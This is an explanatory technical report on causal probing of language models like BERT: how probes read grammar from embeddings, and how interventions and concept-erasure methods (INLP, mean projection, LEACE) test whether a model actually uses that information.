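# Testing which features a language model uses by altering its embeddings

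## What a probe shows, and why the test changes embeddings

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that could appear at a given place in a text. Along the way, it computes long lists of numbers, from which researchers can recover a good deal of grammar, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or which noun a phrase modifies. But the model may not use that information when it predicts a word. To test whether it does, an experimenter can change the information inside the network, let the computation finish, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls this method causal probing.

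### Tokens, layers and embeddings

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018 and that much of the early work used, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. In every layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from one position to another, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" is different in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans. In this report, an embedding is the context-dependent vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller version of the model with 12 layers and embeddings of 768 numbers, and a larger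 one with 24 layers and embeddings of 1,024.

BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict missing tokens from the words on both sides. Most of the missing tokens are replaced by a special [MASK] token. To fill a blank, the model takes the embedding at the blank after the last layer, computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Before the first layer, the embedding at the blank contains little more than its position and the fact that it is a blank. Any information it contains in later layers about the subject of the sentence came from other positions through attention.

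The GPT models and today's widely used chat systems are decoder models. In a decoder, each position receives information only from positions to its left, and the model predicts the next token from the embedding of the last token. Given "The boy with the keys", it predicts the verb from the embedding at "keys". An experimenter who wants the embedding that the model uses directly for its prediction therefore takes the one at the blank in BERT and the one at the last token before the verb in a decoder.

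### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of a sentence from another model's embeddings. To build a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs several thousand sentences through BERT, stores the embeddings at one layer, labels each as singular or plural, and trains a classifier to predict the labels, leaving BERT unchanged. If the classifier does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the embeddings at that layer encode the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes probing as one of the prominent ways to analyse language models and reviews its limitations.

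The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs "singular" if the sum is above a threshold. A non-linear probe has one or more layers between the embedding and the output, and can detect patterns that no weighted sum can.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer linear or more flexible probes, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) set out both cases in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A flexible probe with enough training data can memorise the right answers almost regardless of what the embeddings contain, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes the same worry, that the probe may have "learned the task". Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. This language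 model fits the definition of a probe, but nobody would conclude from good captions that the image encoder has learned English. The case for flexible probes is that neural networks are non-linear throughout, and their early and middle layers need not represent a property in a form that a weighted sum can recover. A linear probe's failure therefore does not prove that the property is absent.

Sentence structure is harder to probe for than grammatical number, which has two values, because a parse tree relates all the words of a sentence to one another. In a dependency tree, each word is attached to the word it depends on, and a single root, usually the main verb, is at the top. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "store" is right next to "was", but the path between them in the tree has four steps, while the path from "chef" to "was" has one.

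Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT's embeddings reproduce such trees in their geometry. Their distance probe predicts the number of steps between words i and j as

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the embeddings of the two words and B is a matrix that the probe learns. In words: subtract one embedding from the other, let B pick out and weight the directions that matter for syntax, and take the squared length of what remains. Training adjusts B until the predictions come as close as possible to the true distances in a corpus of parsed sentences. A separate depth probe predicts how many steps lie between a word and the root, as ‖Bhᵢ‖², with a matrix B of its own. Both probes are linear in the sense that B does nothing except multiply and add.

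To rebuild each sentence's tree, Hewitt and Manning joined its words along the shortest predicted distances. Using layer 15 of the larger BERT, they placed 82.5% of the tree's edges correctly, compared with 48.9% from linking each word to its neighbour. A stricter comparison used a network with random, untrained weights that still mixed information between words. It reached 59.8%, so the probe alone does not account for BERT's score. A matrix B with 64 or 128 rows did as well as a larger one, although the embeddings had up to 1,024 coordinates, so the syntax occupied only a limited set of directions, called a subspace.

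Researchers still use the technique. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) extended the distance probe beyond linear transformations, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) used structural probes to track how syntax builds up across layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains the same distance probe, with 64 rows, at every layer of the models it studies.

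### Encoded or used

A probe that recovers the syntax tree from BERT's embeddings does not show that BERT uses the tree when it chooses a verb. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, and a nearby noun of the other number, called an attractor, can lead a model to choose the wrong form. Hewitt and Manning note that the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than any attractor is, which could explain how a model gets agreement right, but the probe does not test that explanation. A companion essay, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, explains that a probe shows only whether the model encodes a phenomenon in a form that this probe can extract, which is a stand-in for the question researchers began with.

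A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use, since the property is already present in the input. An embedding that preserves enough about a sentence's words and their order also preserves enough to work out its structure. The probe is trained on labels, so it will find whatever predicts them, whether or not any later layer uses that information.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) ran a controlled test of whether probe accuracy shows that a model uses a property, with tense, subject number and object number as the properties. For each one, some models were trained on a task that required it and others on a version that did not. When the word vectors were learned from scratch for the task, probes did about equally well on both groups of models. This is direct evidence that probe accuracy does not measure use, although the models were small and built for the experiment.

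### Splitting the model at layer k

To test for use, an experimenter has to intervene. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, give the set-up a compact notation. Cut the model M after layer k. The lower part, Mₖ₋, turns a sentence s into embeddings z. The upper part, Mₖ₊, turns z into an output y, such as the probabilities for a blank:

z = Mₖ₋(s)  
y = Mₖ₊(z)

Run one after the other, the two parts are simply the original model. The intervention replaces z by an altered version z′ and runs the upper part on that:

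y′ = Mₖ₊(z′)

The sentence's words and the model's weights stay the same. If z′ differs from z only in the property under test, any difference between y and y′ comes from that property. Depending on the experiment, z is either the embeddings of all the tokens or the embedding of just one, often the token at the blank.

Canby and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The right verb is "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular, but the attractor, "keys", is plural. As an invented example, suppose that the embedding at the blank had just two coordinates, (3, −2). The first holds the grammatical number of the subject and the second that of the nearest noun, with positive meaning singular and negative meaning plural. Suppose also that the upper part of the model uses only the first coordinate, and predicts "locks" if it is positive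 and "lock" if it is negative.

| Embedding given to the upper part | Subject | Nearest noun | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2), the original | singular | plural | locks |
| (−3, −2) | plural | plural | lock |
| (3, 2) | singular | singular | locks |

A probe for the subject's number and a probe for the nearest noun's number would both be perfectly accurate here, because the embedding encodes both properties. Only the interventions show which property the model uses to choose the verb. Reversing the subject's number changes the verb, but reversing the nearest noun's number does not, which is called a null result. In a real embedding, each property would be spread over many coordinates, and most of the effort goes into finding the right ones.

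A probe can also go wrong in a way that its accuracy would hardly reveal. In ordinary text, the noun just before a verb usually has the same number as the subject, so a probe for the subject's number might learn to add the two coordinates together. For the original embedding it would get 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, and correctly predict "singular", even though the model ignores one of the two coordinates. Tucker and colleagues therefore distinguish the features of z that the probe uses from those that the upper part of the model uses. The two sets may coincide, overlap or have nothing in common, and the experiment tests which is the case. This makes the dispute over flexible probes less pressing, because if a probe has learned to parse by itself, alterations based on it will change its answer but not the model's output.

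### Why not rewrite the sentence?

Researchers also run an easier experiment, in which they change "boy" to "boys" and see whether the model switches to "lock". But the new word changes the input to every layer, including information other than number. If the verb changes, the experimenter learns that the model is sensitive to the difference between "boy" and "boys", but not which layer carries the subject's number or whether the information a probe found there affects the verb.

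Some properties can't be isolated by rewriting the text. Tucker and colleagues use the sentence "I shot the elephant wearing my pajamas", followed by the question of who wore the pajamas. The sentence has two parses, one in which the speaker wore them and one in which the elephant did. Rewording it to force one reading would change the input as well as the structure. If the model represents both parses, altering the embedding z can move it from one to the other without changing any words.

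Rewriting the sentence has some advantages over altering z. It tests the whole route from words to output, including the lower part of the model, which an intervention at layer k does not test. In the two-coordinate example, the switch from "locks" to "lock" doesn't show how well the model works out the number of the subject from the words. Rewriting also needs no probe, so a faulty probe can't mislead the experimenter. Finally, any embedding computed from a real sentence is one that the model can produce, while a vector edited by an experimenter may not be.

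### From the first intervention to four methods

*Under the Hood* (2018) describes an early intervention through a probe. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues worked with a language model built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in an internal state, which it updates at each word. They trained probes to read the number of the verb from these states. The probe on the hidden state of the upper layer was correct 90% of the time on average when the model went on to prefer the right verb, and 62% when it went on to prefer the wrong one. When the model preferred the wrong verb, the information was often already faulty at the subject, well before any attractor.

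So they stopped the LSTM just after the subject, used the probes to predict the verb's number, and calculated how the state would have to change to bring that prediction closer to the correct answer. They moved the state a small step in that direction and let the model continue. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 …", the unaltered model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the intervention, "suggests" scored clearly higher, and the scores of the words in between had barely changed. Later states also changed, including in components of the network they had not altered, so the correction carried forward.

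On a standard set of 41 agreement sentences, the model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of only three sentences. A companion set of 369 nonsense variants, which keep the grammar but swap the words, provides better evidence. Accuracy on that set rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the LSTM actually uses, and the result gives that conclusion some support. However, they pushed the model only towards the correct number, so the result doesn't show whether pushing it towards the wrong number would make it choose the wrong verb form.

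Later methods alter the property more thoroughly and make z′ in four main ways. Removal deletes the property without replacing it, turning (3, −2) into (0, −2). A method called amnesic probing applied removal to BERT in 2020. AlterRep, from 2021, uses linear classifiers to push the embedding across the boundary between one value and the other, for example from (3, −2) to (−3, −2). In the same year, Tucker and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the embedding in many small steps until a probe predicted the parse they wanted. An interchange intervention copies all or part of an embedding from the model's run on another sentence, such as "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door".

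## Choosing the sentences and stating the prediction

All four methods need sentences in which the property under test affects which word or answer is right. Many sentences don't qualify. In "The girl saw the boy with the [MASK]", the final phrase can describe the boy or how the girl saw him, but "telescope" fits the blank either way. An experimenter could switch the model from one reading to the other and see no change in the output. The blank has to be somewhere that different words fit the two readings, and the experimenter should write down which words go with which reading before the run.

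### Ambiguous sentences

In one design, every sentence has two legitimate parses. Tucker and colleagues built four sets, or suites, of such sentences. They wrote out both parse trees for each sentence and made a separate altered embedding for each tree.

| Suite | Example | Parse | Output it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, 243 sentences | The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling. | Two clauses: she saw the boy, and the dog was falling | "was", "is" |
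| | | One clause: she saw that both were falling | "were", "are" |
| NP/Z, 60 sentences | When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran. | "The vet" is the subject of "ran" | adverbs, such as "immediately" |
| | | "The vet" is the object of "scratched" | nouns and pronouns, such as "she" |
| Relative clause, 192 sentences | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | The clause describes the women and the men | an answer starting in "The smart women" |
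| | | The clause describes only the men | an answer starting in "rich men" |
| NP/VP, 144 sentences | The woman saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | The phrase modifies "saw" | "The woman" |
| | | The phrase modifies "the boy" | "the boy" |

The Coordination sentences follow one template with five slots and three possible words for each, giving 3⁵ = 243 sentences. Tucker and colleagues compared five candidate words at the blank: "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". In a follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues counted "as" with the plural verbs, presumably because "saw the boy and the dog as tall" also groups the two nouns together. If BERT uses the parse, altering an embedding towards the one-clause reading should raise the combined share of "were", "are" and "as", and altering it towards the two-clause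 reading should lower that share.

Linguists call a sentence NP/Z when its first verb can take either a noun phrase as its object or no object (zero). Tucker and colleagues used 60 such sentences, taking 24 from a psycholinguistic study by Tabor and Hutchins (2004) and generating 36 from a template. Their 18 candidate words were the model's most likely predictions across these sentences, with both original and altered embeddings. The list therefore includes words that became more likely when the embeddings were altered, but choosing it required the results of the experiment. The grammar still determined which words belonged to which parse, so the prediction could have failed. Choosing the candidates from unaltered runs would be safer.

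For the relative clause and NP/VP suites, the model was a version of BERT further trained to answer questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in the text. In the relative clause example, the possible answers "The smart women and rich men" and "rich men" both end at "men", so only the start distinguishes them. Tucker and colleagues added up the start probabilities of the words in each noun phrase. In the NP/VP suite, they paired each verb with a suitable noun, such as "saw" with "telescope" and "poked" with "stick", so that both readings made sense.

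With ambiguous sentences, the experimenter never has to push the model towards a wrong answer. Tucker and colleagues contrast this with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, which make tiny changes to an image to produce a wrong label. If the model initially favours neither reading, its output can also shift towards either one.

A model may strongly favour one reading, or the candidate words may not reflect its reading. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, checked for this in decoders by giving each ambiguous fragment two unambiguous versions. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" leaves only the first option, and replacing it with "arrived"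 leaves only the second. If switching between these two versions doesn't change the probabilities of the comma and "was", intervening on the parse probably won't either. For one of their three sentence types, the model gave little probability to either candidate after a version that should have favoured "was". It gave the most to "to", which doesn't show which reading the model had. Hanna and Mueller dropped that type from their later analyses.

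### Relative clauses with attractors

Other test sentences have one correct parse, and the experimenter alters the embedding towards an incorrect one. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AlterRep, uses sentences such as "The skater that the officers love [MASK] happy". The blank is outside the relative clause, so the verb agrees with "skater" and should be "is". A verb inside the clause would agree with "officers", the attractor. The property under test is whether the blank is inside or outside the clause. For each sentence, Ravfogel and colleagues made two altered embeddings, one encoding "inside" and the other "outside".

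They derived three predictions for a model that follows English grammar. In sentences with an attractor, the "inside" embedding should make the wrong verb more probable than the original embedding does, and the "outside" embedding should make it less probable.

They also predicted that nothing would change in sentences where the clause boundary does not affect the verb. In "The officers that love the skaters [MASK] nice", both nouns are plural, so the verb is "are" whether the blank is inside or outside the clause. "The officer [MASK] nice" has no relative clause. These control sentences help rule out the possibilities that the intervention simply damaged the embedding or altered number directly, since either would probably increase errors here too. The control is not perfect, because damage that would cause an error in a harder sentence may not cause one in an easy sentence.

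The third prediction concerned the study's five kinds of relative clause, which include "that the employee welcomed" and "welcomed by the employee". If BERT represents their boundaries in a shared, abstract way, an alteration learned from one kind should also work on the others. A failure would be evidence against a shared representation, but BERT could still use a separate representation for each kind.

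The original embeddings gave the wrong verb a probability of only 8% on average, which left little room for the "outside" embedding to lower it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the sentences on which BERT had originally given the wrong verb a higher probability than the correct one. Almost any disturbance might reduce the error on these sentences, so an experimenter also needs to know how random alterations affect them.

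### Sentences for training the probe

AlterRep needs classifiers that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside it, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained these on separate sentences. They put all the verbs in the past tense because most English past-tense verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural. With present-tense verbs, the classifiers might have learned to detect number as well as clause boundaries. The intervention would then have altered number too, and the model might have changed its verb for that reason alone. Their passive clauses, such as "that was welcomed by the employee", are an exception, since "was" marks number.

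They also paired the relative clauses with coordination controls, which have nearly the same words in nearly the same order but no relative clause:

- My cousin that liked the book hated movies.
- My cousin liked the book and hated movies.

"Book" is inside a relative clause in the first sentence and outside one in the second, so a classifier can't succeed by learning which words tend to occur in relative clauses. The examples outside a clause also included words from the first sentence, such as "cousin". A classifier that only recognised sentences containing a relative clause would get those wrong.

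### Committing to the prediction

None of the three predictions about relative clauses specifies a layer. Ravfogel and colleagues intervened on each layer in turn and found the expected pattern only in the middle ones. This is weaker evidence than finding it in a layer chosen in advance.

A list of predictions in a finished paper also can't show when the researchers wrote it. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, addressed this by committing a dated record of the design, predictions and analysis to version control before collecting the data for each confirmatory experiment. The study used NP/Z sentences to test whether a first reading that turns out to be wrong still affects what a model writes next, in 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. An appendix lists the outcome of every prediction, including the failures. For example, Ding predicted that a comparison borrowed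 from research on human readers would come out positive, but it did so in only 4 of 12 models. Ding defined the study's main measure after inspecting two models, but tested it on 48 groups of sentences set aside until the analysis was final.

Adding a comma to "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" removes the misleading reading, but it also changes the punctuation. To separate these effects, Ding also measured the effect of the comma with "slept" in place of "hunted", where the misleading reading can't arise, and subtracted it from the first measurement. The difference is the part of the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object.

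### Scoring the output

Only a few of the tokens in BERT's vocabulary bear on the prediction. For the Coordination and NP/Z suites, Tucker and colleagues divided each candidate's probability by the total for all candidates, then added up the shares belonging to each parse. Ravfogel and colleagues used only "is" and "are", and calculated the probability of error as

P(error) = P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(right))

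The invented numbers below are for a sentence in which "is" is right.

| Embedding | "is" | "are" | All other words | P(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Altered, case A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Altered, case B | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.20 |

In case A, some probability has moved from the right verb to the wrong one. In case B, the model has almost stopped predicting either verb, which suggests that the intervention has badly damaged the embedding. Normalising gives both cases the same score.

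Many researchers instead report the difference between the two words' logits, the scores the model turns into probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that this difference equals the log-odds between the two words. If d is the right word's logit minus the wrong word's, then P(error) = 1 / (1 + eᵈ), so the two measures contain the same information and neither distinguishes case A from case B.

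The simplest remedy is to report the candidates' total probability before and after the intervention, which is 0.65 for the original, 0.50 in case A and 0.005 in case B. Reporting each candidate's probability also helps, because the difference between them can shrink when the right word becomes less likely or when the wrong one becomes more likely, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both logits and probabilities over the full vocabulary, partly to separate changes in the words of interest from changes across the whole vocabulary. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the difference between the full-vocabulary probabilities of the right and wrong answers, which would be 0.30 in case A and 0.003 in case B.

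The written prediction should name the measure, because the choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared interventions at different words of a prompt in GPT-2 XL. In one set-up, the effect was larger at the last word of the subject than at its middle words when measured by probability (1.74 times as large), but smaller when measured by logit difference (0.77 times as large).

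Accuracy, the share of sentences in which the right verb is more probable than the wrong one, is a coarser measure. It would not change in the table above, because "is" remains more probable than "are" throughout. Ravfogel and colleagues preferred the probability of error because it is more sensitive, but they also reported accuracy, since the ranking determines which word the model would choose.

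### Testing the difference

Tucker and colleagues compared scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, treating the two parses of a sentence like two treatments given to the same patient. For each sentence, they subtracted the plural share under the singular parse from the plural share under the plural parse. They then ranked the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and added up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the parse has no effect, the two sums should be about equal.

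Suppose four sentences give differences of +0.10, +0.06, +0.04 and −0.01. When these are ranked by size, ignoring sign, the positive ranks add up to 9 and the one negative rank is 1. Of the 16 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, 2 give a result at least this favourable, so it would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. Four sentences are therefore too few to meet the 1% threshold that Tucker and colleagues set. Their test was one-sided because the prediction has a direction.

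They compared the altered embeddings with the original and with each other. Comparing the two parses is more informative, because any intervention may shift the output somewhat. If both parses raised the plural share by the same amount, each would differ from the original, but the model would not be responding to the parse.

The test treats the sentences as independent, but the 243 Coordination sentences are built from just 15 words. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the effect is consistent within the template, but is much weaker evidence that it holds for other sentences.

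### What templates and short word lists leave out

A model can also do well on the verbs chosen for a test and badly on others. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that correctly prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but wrongly prefers "exists" to "exist". This model scores 1 on a test that uses only "be", but 0.5 if the test counts both verbs equally.

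Newman and colleagues then tested real models, without interventions, on hundreds of verbs. For sentences in which the verb follows an opening like "The bankers knew the officer", the larger BERT scored 0.89 with the usual handful of verbs and 0.67 with the long list. A short list can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater [MASK] are young", BERT preferred "like" to the correct "likes", but it correctly conjugated the verbs it ranked as most probable, such as "meets". An intervention that changes "is" to "are" may therefore reveal little about rarer verbs. Even the long list was incomplete, because Newman and colleagues could use only the verbs whose two forms were both single tokens in this model's vocabulary, which were 980 of their 3,562.

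Templates also remove redundant clues that a model trained on ordinary English might rely on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small model trained on agreement sentences in which each attractor's number is random and independent of the subject's. This prevents the model from guessing the subject's number from a neighbouring noun.

Testing on more sentences can show how far a result extends. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit (a small set of model components) that handles agreement on other templates, naturalistic sentences and 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. With the new verbs, the intervention still moved the output 85% of the way to its natural target. The circuit also kept working after most changes to one of the templates, but not when an adverb was added before the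 verb.

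## Removing a property from the embedding

The simplest intervention is to delete a property from the embedding and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the subject's number changes (3, −2) to (0, −2), and nothing the model uses then favours "locks" over "lock".

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* and ran it on the smaller BERT. In their main experiments they removed six properties, one at a time, from the embeddings after the last layer:

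- dependency labels, which name a word's relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object (41 labels)
- fine-grained parts of speech (45 labels)
- coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb (12 labels)
- types of named entity (19 labels)
- whether a word starts a phrase
- whether a word ends a phrase

BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time when that word was visible in the input, and about 57% of the time when [MASK] replaced it. The figures below are for visible words unless stated otherwise.

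### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar and colleagues deleted properties using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to remove gender bias from word vectors. For a property with two values, INLP works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the embeddings. The classifier learns a weight vector w.
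2. Subtract from each embedding x its component along w:

   x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

The weighted sum w·x′ is now zero for every embedding, so this classifier can no longer tell the two values apart. (The vectors for which the sum is zero form the classifier's nullspace.) The procedure then trains a new classifier on the altered embeddings and removes its direction as well, repeating this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing that value.

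If the classifier in the two-coordinate example learns w = (1, 0), a single round turns (3, −2) into (0, −2). If it instead learns to add the coordinates, like the faulty probe described earlier, then w = (1, 1) and the result is (2.5, −2.5). The first coordinate is still positive, so the model still predicts "locks". A second classifier can pick up some of the remaining information along (1, −1), but removing that direction leaves (0, 0), which erases the nearest noun's number as well as the subject's.

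Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but INLP also removes far more directions. A classifier for 41 dependency labels has 41 weight vectors, so each round can remove 41 directions. At that rate, 20 rounds would remove 820, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's embeddings.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why INLP needs so many rounds. The usual classifier, a support vector machine, chooses its direction from the examples near the boundary between the two values and largely ignores the rest. Their alternative, mean projection, uses all of them. It takes the average embedding for each value, μ₁ and μ₂, and removes the direction that connects them:

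w = μ₁ − μ₂  
x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

Mean projection removes the direction between the average embeddings of two groups, so that the averages coincide. For gender in word vectors, one mean projection achieved the same result as 10 to 15 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). When Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random projections after it, they reproduced INLP's other effects on the vectors, which suggests that INLP's later rounds remove directions more or less at random. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme embeddings can pull an average away from the bulk of the data.

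LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, also takes account of how the coordinates vary together. Its formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the embeddings. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The result is the part of the embedding that is linearly related to the property, which LEACE subtracts from x. For a property with two values, this is at most one direction in the whitened space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

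Belrose and colleagues prove that after LEACE no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than one that ignores the embedding and always gives the same output. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on the examples with a given label is at least its loss on their average embedding. If all the labels have the same average embedding, the classifier therefore can't do better than a constant output. Conversely, if no linear classifier can beat a constant output, the averages must be equal. Many transformations make the averages equal. Of the affine ones (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance.

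When the property has two values, mean projection also makes the averages equal, so it has the same guarantee. The two methods give different results when properties are correlated. Suppose the first coordinate is always 3 or −3 and the second is always 2 or −2. Suppose also that singular and plural subjects are equally common, and that the nearest noun has the same number as the subject in three out of four sentences. The average embedding is then (3, 1) for singular subjects and (−3, −1) for plural ones. Mean projection turns (3, −2) into (0.9, −2.7), so the model still predicts "locks". LEACE turns (3, −2) into (0, −3), removing the whole first coordinate and the part of the second that can be predicted from the first. Averaged over all sentences, the squared change is 10 for LEACE and 10.3 for mean projection.

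None of these methods is guaranteed to remove information that a non-linear classifier could find. In *Null It Out*, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. BERT's later layers are also non-linear, so they may still use what remains. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without doing other damage, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

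### Two controls and the original result

Almost any change to an embedding can lower a model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they removed the same number of directions but chose them at random. If that lowers accuracy as much as removing the property does, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

In the other control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted labels by attaching 32 extra numbers to each altered embedding, with a different set for each label, and training the output layer to use them. If accuracy returns, the missing label is enough to explain the loss; otherwise, the intervention must have removed something else too. But the extra training can itself improve predictions, so accuracy may recover even if something else was removed. When they added labels to unaltered embeddings and trained in the same way, accuracy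 rose 3 to 4 points above BERT's original score.

Removing named-entity types reduced accuracy from 94.00% to 83.14%, while removing random directions reduced it to 92.56%. Removing phrase starts or phrase ends slightly raised accuracy, to 94.21% and 94.32% respectively. Yet a probe could identify phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. BERT's last-layer embeddings therefore encode phrase boundaries that the output layer does not seem to need.

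Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much accuracy BERT lost, and the rank correlation was close to zero (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions removed, which also affects the loss, ranged from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues caution against ranking properties by these losses. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a single property that a probe reads easily and that can be removed without lowering BERT's accuracy is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee a loss.

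Accuracy also fell more for some kinds of words than for others. With the target word masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.29% to 16.64%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "say" in place of "of".

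### The 2025 re-run

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with all three removal methods for the three properties whose data were still available. For mean projection, they used one direction per label, from the average of all the other embeddings to the average for that label. The table gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without any intervention was 94.12%.

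| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, re-run | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the re-run, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12. For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the large losses after INLP can't be attributed to the loss of either property specifically. INLP passed this control only for coarse parts of speech.

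The random control also almost certainly deleted everything in the embedding, because 779 random directions are enough to span an embedding of 768 numbers. The same score, 4.67%, appears in the masked experiments of both studies where the control removed more than 768 directions, and is probably what BERT gets when it gives the same answer every time. INLP's 779 directions overlapped, so removing them lowered the rank of the embeddings (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 629, from 739 to 110. The control doesn't show that INLP found worthless directions, because hardly anything was left to compare after so much deletion.

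This also explains the biggest disagreement with the original study, on fine parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of the 768 directions, so their random control kept 183 and still reached 56.47%. In the re-run, INLP needed more rounds and removed 765 directions, which left the random control with three. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to random factors in INLP, such as the initial weights, so whether a property passed the test depended partly on chance.

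Mean projection and LEACE give clearer results. Removing 41 random directions hardly affected BERT, while removing the dependency labels lowered accuracy by 14.5 points more than the random control with mean projection and by 6.9 points more with LEACE. The corresponding differences were 28.5 and 23.1 points for fine parts of speech, and 7.2 and 3.8 points for coarse ones. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties to predict words, but most of the original 87-point loss for dependency labels came from damage unrelated to those labels.

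The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because BERT lost about twice as much accuracy with mean projection as with LEACE. After either method, a new probe for dependency labels reached 14.33% accuracy, only slightly above the 11.44% from always guessing the most common label. But mean projection changed the embeddings more (their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for LEACE), so some of the additional loss probably came from removing other information.

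Restoring the labels supported the same conclusion. For dependency labels, accuracy returned to 96.75% after mean projection and 96.58% after LEACE, but only to 87.06% after INLP. Retraining the output layer may repair some of the damage by itself, so a comparison that retrained it without the labels would make this control more convincing. The masked and unmasked experiments gave similar results overall. The main results come from a single run on one model, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in the runs they did repeat.

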